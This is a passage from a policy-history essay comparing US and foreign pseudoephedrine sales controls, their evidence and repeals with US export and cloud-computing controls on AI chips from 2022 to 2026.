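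### Mandatory recording in Western Australia

Australia had a similar system, ProjectSTOP, which a company owned by the national pharmacists' guild developed with the Queensland police. It gives pharmacists more discretion than NPLEx does. If a customer has bought pseudoephedrine recently, the pharmacist sees the earlier requests and decides whether to sell. Pharmacists can also record a "safety sale" when they sell because refusing might endanger staff.

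Western Australian pharmacies could use ProjectSTOP voluntarily from April 2007 and had to use it from November 2010. Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, studied almost 2.6 million pseudoephedrine requests from December 2007 to February 2014. They tested whether the monthly number of requests per pharmacy jumped or changed direction when recording became compulsory, after allowing for population growth and the winter peak in colds.

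Total requests did not change suddenly when recording became mandatory. They had been falling by about 3 percent a year, which was too small to distinguish from no change, and afterwards fell by about 7 percent a year. The trend in refusals changed much more, from growth of 14 percent a year under voluntary recording to an estimated decline of 20 percent a year over the whole mandatory period. Refusals stayed level for the first six to eight months of that period before they began to fall.

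Hattingh and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that ProjectSTOP had deterred suspicious buyers. This is plausible, because someone who expects to be refused and recorded has good reason to stay away. However, refusals would also fall if producers sent people with no recent purchases, or if pharmacists became less strict. The study has no comparison state, and the mix of reporting pharmacies changed, from only 270 at the start to nearly all pharmacies by 2011.

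The study also did not measure labs or drug use. It cites the Australian Crime Commission, which found that methamphetamine imports had grown since 2010 without a fall in domestic production. Supporters in the United States cited large numbers of refused sales as a sign of success, while in Western Australia the encouraging sign was a fall in refusals. Neither figure can show whether tracking worked without better evidence of how much medicine reached producers.

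### Police access and the courts

Kentucky law lets police inspect pharmacy logs at random and without a warrant. Pitcock argued on appeal that the search of the records violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Kentucky Court of Appeals rejected the argument in 2009. According to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Law* (2010), the judges held that only the pharmacy could object to the search, because the buyer had "no proprietary interest" in its records. They also ruled that federal medical privacy law does not protect records of nonprescription purchases.

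This left buyers with very little protection. Pitcock had no right to object, despite having a reason to. The pharmacies did have that right, but they had little reason to use it because they were immune from lawsuits.

Police had always been able to read a shop's paper log, but they had to go to the shop to do it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that letting them search every shop's records online had much greater privacy implications, and it had already blocked a similar bill in 2010 over privacy. Officers in other states would also have been able to see Californians' purchases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that police in California needed a warrant to see prescription records, so the tracking bill would give buyers of ordinary Sudafed less privacy than patients with prescriptions. The rival prescription bill had raised no privacy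 concerns, but it would have made the medicine harder for some customers to buy.

As safeguards, the bill would have recorded every police search under the officer's own access code, and it said that one refused purchase should not lead to an investigation without probable cause. The committee was more worried about Appriss, which would not have been a party to the state's agreement. It was unclear what California could do if the company gave manufacturers the names of people who bought their products.

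Federal law still limited how anyone could use logbook information. GAO describes police using the records only in methamphetamine cases, and the California committee discussed marketing as a risk but gave no example. There is therefore no good evidence that the logs were used for other purposes in these years, though outsiders would find it hard to detect misuse of a database that police can search without a warrant.

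In a later case, *USA v. Motley* (2023), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his opioid records in Nevada's prescription database. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in its *United States v. Motley Amicus Brief* that Nevada lets police search the database without showing cause. The court relied on the government's long and pervasive regulation of opioids, so the ruling does not settle the question for cold medicine. But its reasoning implies that buyers' claim to privacy weakens as a government regulates a product more closely and for longer.

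## 2006 to 2026: prescription-only laws, imported supply and the rules that remain

### Oregon, Mississippi and parts of Missouri

A prescription requirement makes pooled buying much harder than electronic tracking does, because every recruit needs a doctor's approval before going to the pharmacy.

Oregon was the first state to adopt a prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine, in July 2005, according to *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary* by the legislative analyst Droppers (2021). The requirement took effect a year later. Mississippi followed in July 2010, and some cities and counties in Missouri passed their own ordinances. Oregon and Mississippi both moved pseudoephedrine into Schedule III, a stricter class of controlled drugs than the Schedule V that Oklahoma had used. Mississippi's Schedule III also contains ketamine and anabolic steroids, according to the Mississippi Legislature's *Senate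 Bill No. 2119* (2021).

Most legislatures decided against requiring prescriptions. GAO counted at least 69 prescription bills in 18 states between 2010 and the start of 2013, but Oregon and Mississippi remained the only states with a statewide rule.

Police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO they knew of no lab that had got its pseudoephedrine by forging prescriptions or visiting several doctors, two methods people use to get painkillers. A drug task force in Missouri had found prescribed pseudoephedrine in at least three labs, but no evidence that anyone had forged a prescription or that a doctor had acted illegally.

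### Buying across the state line

It was easier to drive to a state without the prescription rule. When Oregon's narcotics officers asked police to trace the pseudoephedrine found at labs, every source police could identify was a neighboring state, usually Washington. People with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 pseudoephedrine purchases in neighboring states between October 2011 and August 2012.

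The figure for Mississippi was over 172,000, counted from the date each neighboring state joined NPLEx, the shared electronic log. Many of these buyers probably just had colds. A sheriff's office on the Gulf Coast believed a substantial share of the medicine went to labs, but the purchase records cannot confirm this. They also don't show how many Mississippians shopped across the border before the law, because the neighboring states joined NPLEx at about the same time as the law or later.

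Two neighboring states changed their own laws. In 2011 Arkansas began requiring a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or military identity card. It also required pharmacists to decide whether each customer had a genuine medical need. Walmart responded by requiring prescriptions from all its customers in Arkansas, although the law did not. In 2012 Alabama began requiring a prescription from residents of any state that had a prescription rule.

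These laws in effect extended Mississippi's rule into Arkansas and Alabama. They also made access depend on where a customer lived, so a Mississippian who fell ill while visiting Alabama could not buy the medicine without a prescription, although Alabama residents could.

### Did the prescription rule close labs?

Lab incidents fell in both states. Oregon had more than 600 in 2004. The number had fallen by nearly 63 percent by 2005, before the prescription rule took effect, and it kept falling afterwards. In Mississippi, incidents fell by 66 percent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011.

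But incidents also fell in neighboring states. Among Oregon's neighbors, the drop from 2005 to 2011 ranged from 76 percent in California to 94 percent in Washington. From 2009 to 2011, incidents fell by 54 to 57 percent in all of Mississippi's neighbors except Tennessee. If Mississippi had only matched those three states, it would have recorded roughly 410 to 430 incidents in 2011 instead of 321. That difference is worthwhile, but much smaller than Mississippi's full 66 percent drop.

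GAO tried to isolate the effect in Oregon with a statistical model. It compared the change in Oregon's lab rate with the change in states that had no such rule:

Effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

The model used yearly data and the logarithm of labs per 100,000 people, so it measured proportional changes, treating a fall from 200 labs to 20 the same as one from 2,000 to 200. GAO adjusted for region, demographics, distance from Mexico, police numbers, drug arrests and other factors. It estimated that the prescription rule had cut Oregon's lab rate by 97 percent, which it reported as "over 90 percent".

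Two studies published in 2012 found no such effect. One was by James Cunningham and colleagues, the other by Christopher Stomberg and Arun Sharma for the Cascade Policy Institute, a think tank in Portland. GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in method and data:

| Study | Measure of labs | Comparison | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Yearly rate per 100,000 people, as a logarithm | States across the country, without California | Region, population, policing, distance from Mexico and others |
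| Cunningham and colleagues | Monthly number of seizures | Neighboring states | Patterns in the monthly series |
| Stomberg and Sharma | An index of seizures | Change over time against other states | Regional and time trends only |

The data also changed during 2012, when federal officials added more than 30,000 incidents to the national database, some from as far back as 1998. GAO extracted its figures that October, after the other two studies had come out. Its more complete data are an advantage, but the additions alone don't show which comparison was better.

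The size of GAO's estimate is open to doubt for two good reasons. First, its "before" period includes the 2004 peak, and Oregon had moved the medicine behind the counter in 2005, so some of the earlier fall could be counted as an effect of the prescription rule. Second, GAO's regional adjustment accounted for differences in the number of labs, but not for a faster decline in the West, where labs disappeared very quickly, as Washington's 94 percent drop shows. A comparison with neighboring states handles this second problem better.

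GAO also compared Oregon with an artificial state, a weighted mix of real ones chosen to resemble Oregon before the law. Oregon again did better, and GAO did not find the same result when it ran the test on Washington, Idaho and Nevada, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the artificial state matched Oregon's earlier history poorly, so GAO could confirm only that labs had fallen, not by how much.

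Southeastern Missouri may be a fairer test. From 2010 to 2011, incidents fell by nearly half in the area where most communities had adopted the rule, while they rose by almost 7 percent in Missouri as a whole. Because both figures come from the same state, the loss of federal cleanup money that reduced reporting in 2011 affected them equally. However, a producer could avoid a local ordinance by moving to the next county.

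The prescription rule probably reduced the number of labs, but nobody has measured the reduction well. Oregon is a poor place to measure it because labs in the West stayed rare after 2007 with or without the rule.

Officials in Oregon and Mississippi were convinced that their prescription-only laws had worked. Oregon's welfare department had not removed a child from a home with an active lab since 2007, and the number of children Mississippi recorded as endangered by drugs fell 81 percent in the first year. Cleanup costs in Oregon fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011. But methamphetamine remained widely available in Oregon because traffickers brought it in from Mexico and labs in other states.

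### What lawful buyers lost

The best sales data are for Mississippi. GAO compiled them from market research and the state's prescription database. They exclude over-the-counter sales at Walmart, which does not release that data.

| Units in Mississippi | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine without a prescription | 731,522 | 383,313 | 3,328 |
| Pseudoephedrine on prescription | 17,221 | 96,454 | 187,680 |
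| Total pseudoephedrine | 748,743 | 479,767 | 191,008 |
| Phenylephrine, the unrestricted substitute | 1,137,699 | 1,155,900 | 1,087,800 |

Pseudoephedrine sales in Mississippi fell by 74 percent in two years. Some of the lost sales had been going to labs, and some moved to other states. Estimates from neighboring Tennessee of the share of sales going to labs ranged from 3 to 70 percent. Assuming all the remaining sales in Mississippi were lawful, lawful sales there fell by only about 15 percent if labs had been getting 70 percent of the total, and by 73 percent if labs had been getting 5 percent.

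People who gave up pseudoephedrine do not seem to have switched to phenylephrine, since phenylephrine sales also fell slightly. They may have thought it did not work, used other remedies or put up with a blocked nose. Manufacturers had also recalled several phenylephrine products, which makes the sales figures harder to interpret.

Oregon's pharmacy board received a few complaints at first and then none, and Mississippi's received none. Doctors' associations reported little extra work, partly because patients could get a prescription by telephone or fax. So few complaints are weak evidence that the rule put little burden on consumers, because someone who decides that a cold is not worth a call to the doctor has little reason to write to the pharmacy board. GAO concluded that it could not calculate the overall effect on consumers.

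Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, used an experiment to estimate the cost of the restrictions to buyers. They recruited 2,000 people online and asked each to make ten choices between cold medicines. Every choice offered two versions of pseudoephedrine with different restrictions and prices, an unrestricted phenylephrine product, and the option of buying nothing. The researchers priced each restriction by how much cheaper a restricted box had to be before people chose it.

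People needed a discount of $9.68 a box to accept buying from behind the counter, and $14.17 to accept a prescription requirement, not counting the cost of seeing the doctor. They needed a discount of $4.09 to accept phenylephrine instead of pseudoephedrine, or $7.35 if they had bought pseudoephedrine in the past year.

These figures imply a national cost of about $550 million a year for counter sales and $810 million for prescriptions, based on an estimated 57 million boxes sold for lawful use in 2010. Both are far above the $73 million to $93 million that DEA estimated for the federal logbook, but DEA counted only the time spent on new log entries.

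The experiment implies that about two thirds of the burden of a prescription rule comes from putting the medicine behind the counter, which federal law had already done everywhere. On these figures, also requiring a prescription adds only about $4.50 a box to that burden. Oregon's and Mississippi's rule therefore looks less extreme, and the federal one more costly, than legislators had supposed.

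The exact amounts are somewhat doubtful. Nobody in the experiment was ill or spending their own money, and some of the answers were odd. An identity check made no clear difference to people's choices, and they were willing to pay $3.85 more for a box with a purchase limit. Some may have approved of limits as a policy or mostly ignored the prices, either of which would make the dollar figures unreliable.

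### Phenylephrine

The burden on patients also depends on whether the substitute, phenylephrine, works. In 2007, after researchers at the University of Florida challenged the evidence, an FDA advisory committee concluded that the usual 10-milligram dose was effective but asked for studies of higher doses. GAO found that little such work had followed.

Finlay and colleagues were more critical in 2015, writing that there was little evidence that oral phenylephrine worked better than a placebo. The FDA eventually agreed, and in November 2024 it proposed to stop allowing oral phenylephrine in nonprescription decongestants because it was ineffective, not because it was unsafe. If the agency is right, many people who avoided the pharmacy counter had been buying an ineffective decongestant, and the restrictions harmed patients more than anyone counted at the time.

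### Production moves to Mexico

The number of US meth labs collapsed in states with and without prescription rules. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* (Montero, Bourgois and Friedman, 2022) reports that DEA recorded 15,256 lab incidents in 2010 and 890 in 2019. This 94 percent fall is close to the one GAO attributed to Oregon's law. Montero and colleagues see it as a sign that Mexican methamphetamine had displaced the domestic product. Drug users who could buy a purer product cheaply had little reason to collect cold tablets and risk a fire.

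Mexico had meanwhile imposed controls similar to the 2005 Act. Midgette and Reuter explain in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets* that the two countries' rules made large-scale production from pseudoephedrine impractical, so traffickers invested in methods that did not need it. These methods had existed for decades but produced a weaker drug. Technical improvements around 2009 solved that problem, and methamphetamine made this way has dominated the US market since 2014.

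The controls therefore took pseudoephedrine away from large producers, but the methamphetamine that replaced the old supply was stronger. Seized methamphetamine ranged from 20 to 70 percent pure in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the average is nearly 98 percent in recent DEA figures. Prices adjusted for purity have fallen, but it is hard to say by how much because the DEA stopped publishing its price series in 2016.

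Deaths involving methamphetamine have risen sharply. In 2005, people who had taken the drug made up about 6 percent of overdose deaths. In 2021 it killed more than 12,000 people who had not also taken fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and another 20,000 deaths involved both drugs. In the region comprising Kentucky, Tennessee, Mississippi and Alabama, the death rate rose from 0.4 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 11.5 in 2020. Those four states had tried electronic tracking, a prescription rule and restrictions on out-of-state buyers.

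Precursor controls are only partly to blame for this. Midgette and Reuter also point to looser cannabis laws and falling demand for cocaine, which gave traffickers reasons to look for another product. Fentanyl accounts for many of the deaths. Mexican organizations were already making most of the methamphetamine that Americans used, and might have adopted a cheaper method anyway. But the controls gave them a strong reason to find one, and once they had it, limits on cold medicine could do almost nothing to reduce the main supply.

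Midgette and Reuter credit the 2005 Act with a significant but temporary fall in consumption. Dobkin and colleagues detected no significant change in use after the state retail laws, but their comparison between states would miss a nationwide fall, so the two findings do not quite conflict. Disruption in Mexico could equally have caused a nationwide fall, so the Act's effect on consumption remains doubtful.

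### The Czech Republic

The Czech Republic also had many small labs that used cold medicine, but far fewer imports of the finished drug. Of the 300 methamphetamine labs that European Union countries reported in 2017, 264 were Czech. From 2009 the government gradually tightened its rules on medicines containing pseudoephedrine.

Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules had changed in stages, they used a statistical test for points where the average shifts instead of choosing a starting date. They also compared methamphetamine with heroin.

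Petruželka and Barták found no sign that the controls had reduced methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Both rose in 2013, which they link to a new police focus on drugs. The people involved had changed earlier. Arrests of foreign citizens for methamphetamine shifted upwards in mid-2009, and arrests of Vietnamese citizens in early 2010. Official reports describe organized groups setting up industrial labs in a market that small "kitchen" labs had dominated. Producers had bought their medicine in local pharmacies before 2009, and afterwards they got it mainly from neighboring countries.

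Production in the United States moved abroad, while Czech production continued at home using medicine brought in from other countries. In both cases the business shifted towards people who could organize a supply across a border, as one would expect from a rule that makes small purchases difficult and so puts amateurs out of business first.

The Czech evidence has a serious weakness, however, because the arrest data for 2009 were missing and the researchers used estimates instead. The rules began to tighten that year, and the test dated the rise in arrests of foreigners to the same year. Arrests also depend on whom the police choose to pursue. The study is better evidence that the controls did not shrink the market than of exactly when organized groups arrived.

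### Why Oregon and Mississippi gave up the prescription rule

Both states ended the prescription requirement on January 1, 2022. Oregon legislators had considered a similar bill in 2019. Oregon's 2021 bill passed the House 54 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 2, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021) and the Portland Tribune.

The supporters did not argue that the rule had failed. Representative Bill Post, who managed the Oregon bill in the House, said of the old law, "It worked. Meth labs went way down to almost nothing." But production had since moved to Mexico, so patients were going to the doctor to prevent meth labs, which were now rare across the country.

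In Mississippi, Senator Joey Fillingane made a similar point about crystal methamphetamine smuggled from other countries, the Associated Press reported. Some consumers there had also complained that the decongestants sold without a prescription were too weak. The medicine makers' trade group, CHPA, had opposed the prescription rules from the start and called Mississippi's repeal a major victory for consumer health (CHPA, 2021).

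Sheriff Eddie Hawkins of Lowndes County, Mississippi, thought the repeal was a mistake. He had worked for the state's narcotics bureau when its agents were dealing with labs every night and had no time for the organizations importing the drug. In WCBI's *The main ingredient for meth will be more accessible in January 2022*, he predicted that the labs would return and that the state would again have to pay for hazardous waste and foster care.

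His argument had some force, because a rule that has removed a problem will look unnecessary afterwards. The best answer was that labs had also nearly disappeared in states that never required a prescription. Cheap imports had removed most of the demand for homemade methamphetamine, and they would continue after the repeal.

The Mississippi Senate's bill would have expired at the start of 2024, which gave legislators a chance to see whether Hawkins was right. In March 2023 the governor approved a law that removed the expiry date, according to LegiScan's *MS SB2282* (2023), so nothing in the first year had persuaded legislators to restore the old rule, though a year is a short trial.

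### The rules that remain

Neither state could put the medicine back on open shelves, because the 2005 Act still applied. Both in fact kept rules stricter than the federal ones:

| Rule | Federal minimum | Oregon from 2022 | Mississippi from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 3.6 g | 3.6 g | 3.6 g |
| 30-day limit | 9 g | 9 g | 7.2 g |
| Minimum age | None | 18 | 18 |
| Who may sell | Any certified shop | Pharmacies | Pharmacies |
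| Log | Paper or electronic | Electronic, checked before the sale | NPLEx, checked before the sale |

Police in Oregon need a subpoena that the state pharmacy board accepts to see cold-medicine records, while Mississippi's bill gives police real-time access to NPLEx. Oregon's approach addresses much of the earlier criticism that police could search cold-medicine records more easily than prescription records. It also shows that a state can have a stop-sale system without letting police browse its records.

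In its bill, Mississippi also copied Alabama's idea of requiring a prescription from residents of any state that had a prescription rule, but no such state was left by the time the bill took effect.

The federal retail rules are still those of 2006. FDA's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine* explains them to customers. NPLEx has kept growing. When Oregon passed its repeal, 37 other states already used such a system, according to CHPA (2021), up from 19 at the end of 2012.

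Tracking spread to more states while the labs it was meant to prevent became rare. Congress wrote no expiry date into the 2005 Act's retail rules, and the groups with the most influence have had little reason to seek their repeal. The manufacturers already pay for NPLEx and prefer it to prescriptions, and the police find the records useful. Millions of customers each lose a few minutes at the counter, but they are unlikely to campaign about it. Prescription laws were easier to repeal because they were a bigger nuisance and only two states had to be persuaded to drop them.

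## 2022 to 2026: controls on AI chips and cloud computing

### October 2022: a limit on each chip

The US government began to control AI chips nine months after Oregon and Mississippi gave up their prescription rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect on October 7, 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would refuse most applications. BIS wanted to stop China from using AI and supercomputers to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens.

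The rule covered chips that met two tests. A chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 for processing power. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

At 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, more than three times the limit.

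Neither test depended on the size of the order. A student in China who wanted one H100 faced the same licence requirement as a company that wanted 10,000. The control therefore already covered retail quantities, but only for buyers in China. Someone in Ohio could buy as many as they could afford without giving a reason. The exporter also handled all the paperwork, so the student would just have found that nobody could sell them the chip.

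The rule did include one control on bulk. Exporters needed a licence for a wider range of items if the items were going into a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet.

### October 2023: the gaming card

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips made for China with slower chip-to-chip connections. These connections were below the rule's speed threshold, so the chips needed no licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, according to National Law Review, and a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was then enough by itself to require a licence.

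This change brought a consumer product under the export control, although BIS had not lowered the processing limit. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that cost about $1,600, has a TPP of about 5,285. That was already over the limit, but the card's slow connection had kept it outside the earlier rule. Nvidia told investors that month that the new rule covered it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. According to Baker McKenzie, the test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Export Compliance Daily describes a second band for less dense chips, such as those with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density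 of at least 1.6. For these, a seller could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence, and BIS had 25 days to decide whether the sale could proceed.

The density test would have caught many more gaming cards without an exemption. The RTX 4080, the next model down, has a TPP of about 3,100 on a chip of about 380 square millimeters, for a density of about 8. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers did not design or market them for data centers. The 4090 exceeded that limit, but sellers could use the notification procedure for it. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

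The exemption depends partly on how the maker markets the chip, as the blister-pack exemption depended on packaging. But the chip exemption is harder to exploit because it also limits computing power.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also covered more buyers. It extended the licence requirement from China to a longer list of countries, though BIS would normally approve sales to countries not under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips were going.

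One company that commented on the 2022 rule warned that small and medium-sized firms without export lawyers would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was that hard to understand but simplified the calculations. Refusals of lawful sales are hard to count because customers who cannot get a quote rarely complain to the federal government.

The 2023 rule extended the controls toward smaller buyers by adding a product that individuals buy. But this change applied only to buyers abroad, and it did not affect most gamers, even in China.

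### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was the first federal measure to require reports on AI compute inside the United States. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training, its security and its safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and size.

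No ordinary buyer came close to either threshold, but the order set a third, much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. Reporting for these models began at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than for other models, because officials thought the danger was greatest there. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed, about 130 H100s could do that much computation in a month. Their rental estimate implies a cost of roughly $500,000, which a well-funded university group could afford.

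The order required reports but did not forbid anything. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended reporting requirements for a handful of very large companies and perhaps a few biology labs, but did not affect small buyers of chips and cloud computing.

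### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that was much closer to the pharmacy logbook. The rule would have required US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect each one's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number, means of payment and IP address. The companies would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account, and two years is also the minimum for a pharmacy's log.

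The identity check had no minimum quantity, so it would have applied to a foreign student who rented one chip for an hour, and even to free trials. Providers would also have needed to tell which customers were foreign, so Americans would probably have had to answer questions too. A provider would have been excused from these checks if the Commerce Department accepted the provider's program against misuse. Providers would separately have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but this duty would have applied to far fewer customers.

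The proposal's origin helps explain why it had no threshold. Its main legal basis was an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers, who need only a small rented server. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training. Egan and Heim had proposed identity checks only for customers who rented very large amounts of compute. The government's version covered individuals because officials had added AI to an existing effort against hackers.

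The department took comments until the end of April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the basis for the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in place. By June 2026 some members of Congress were proposing a far weaker measure. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The 1988 rules on suspicious orders were similar, but they required chemical dealers to report.

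### The Diffusion rule and its low-volume exemption

In its last week, the Biden administration published the most ambitious of the export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the developer had not published them and the model was trained on more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

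The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies in 18 closely allied countries could import chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo would still get almost none. Every other country had a purchase limit of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

A worldwide licence requirement would have applied to thousands of universities, hospitals and small firms, so BIS exempted low volumes. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these chips did not count toward the national ceiling. At 15,840 TPP per H100, the limit was just under 1,700 chips, the figure the press reported. The White House said the exemption would cover the overwhelming majority of orders.

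The "low volume" limit of 1,700 H100s allows a lot of computing. Running for a year at 30 percent efficiency, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The 1996 Act similarly set limits on cold medicine far above what any patient needed. In both cases, the government did not want to process paperwork from buyers it did not suspect.

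Small buyers were exempt from the limit but still had to identify themselves. According to JD Supra, a buyer had to sign a certification before using the exemption, and BIS had to receive it within 30 days of the shipment. Buyers also had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly maximum. A shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice. A foreign laboratory could therefore have bought a single server, but its name would have gone into a US government file.

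In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and US partners and allies. The withdrawal moved controls away from small buyers in most of the world, who would no longer face even the certification. It also left exporters unsure which earlier rules still applied.

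### Licensed sales to China

In January 2026 the government loosened the first of these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. Under the new rule, BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the seller met certain conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified.

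The 21,000 figure is more than four times the original 4,800. Most chips below 4,800 need no licence, but for chips between the two figures an exporter still has to apply for one and may be refused. The change helps large Chinese companies, whose orders justify the work of applying, much more than it helps a student who wants one card. It did not shift the controls toward small buyers, or clearly away from them.

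On May 31, 2026, BIS addressed confusion left by the Diffusion rule by confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The requirement dated from November 2023, so the guidance presented it as outside the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The guidance restated existing law and did not change any controls on quantity.

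### November 2026: rented compute

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to customers in China. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

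A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop customers from using foreign data centers to get around shipment limits. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which suggests that the agencies had disagreed.

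Exporters now need a licence to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China, other embargoed countries or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the formula above. This threshold is less than half the yearly amount in the Diffusion rule's exemption, and about one 130th of the size at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster. At 30 percent efficiency, 750 H100s would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in a year.

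A provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that operate as a single pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Similar provisions took years to appear in the chemical laws, and most ordinary shops never had to add up a customer's purchases at different branches.

According to Holland & Knight, the 12 million TPP limit covers all of a data center's customers from the listed countries together. A small Chinese firm that rents eight chips would then be safe at a data center with few such customers, but might lose its supplier at one close to the limit. A provider that wants to avoid licences therefore has good reason to refuse Chinese customers of any size. CNBC reported a more limited restriction by Nvidia, which would not sell to companies that rent more than half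 their chips to Chinese customers, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The threshold also protects customers from identity checks less than it appears to. Before shipping chips, an exporter must get information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data center will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before the sale. A data center can't add up its Chinese customers without finding out who all its customers are. Many small customers may therefore have to prove who owns them, even though only the largest will need a licence for their supply.

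The rule can also cover chips already in use. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese customers, it needs permission for the change. Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The one exemption based on type of use is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos an app shows its users. Chinese companies can rent any amount of computing power for these systems if the data center files a report online and the software does nothing else. This will be difficult to enforce because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the seller sees only the rental.

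A second part of the rule, which affects small buyers more directly, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates. Buyers in the first five countries are exempt if they belong to a company based in the United States. This exemption depends on where the owner is based, not on the size of the order, and the same rule formally abolished the Diffusion rule's exemption for low volumes. A Malaysian university that orders a few controlled chips therefore seems to need a licence that it did not need a year earlier.

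The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate rented computing. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, because it applied to chips exported "for" a Chinese company. On this reading, an exporter broke the law if a Chinese customer was using more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS has told companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to report their own violations. DEA similarly surprised retailers in 2004, when it explained the blister-pack exemption six years late, but it did not ask them to report past sales.

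### Bills on the location of chips

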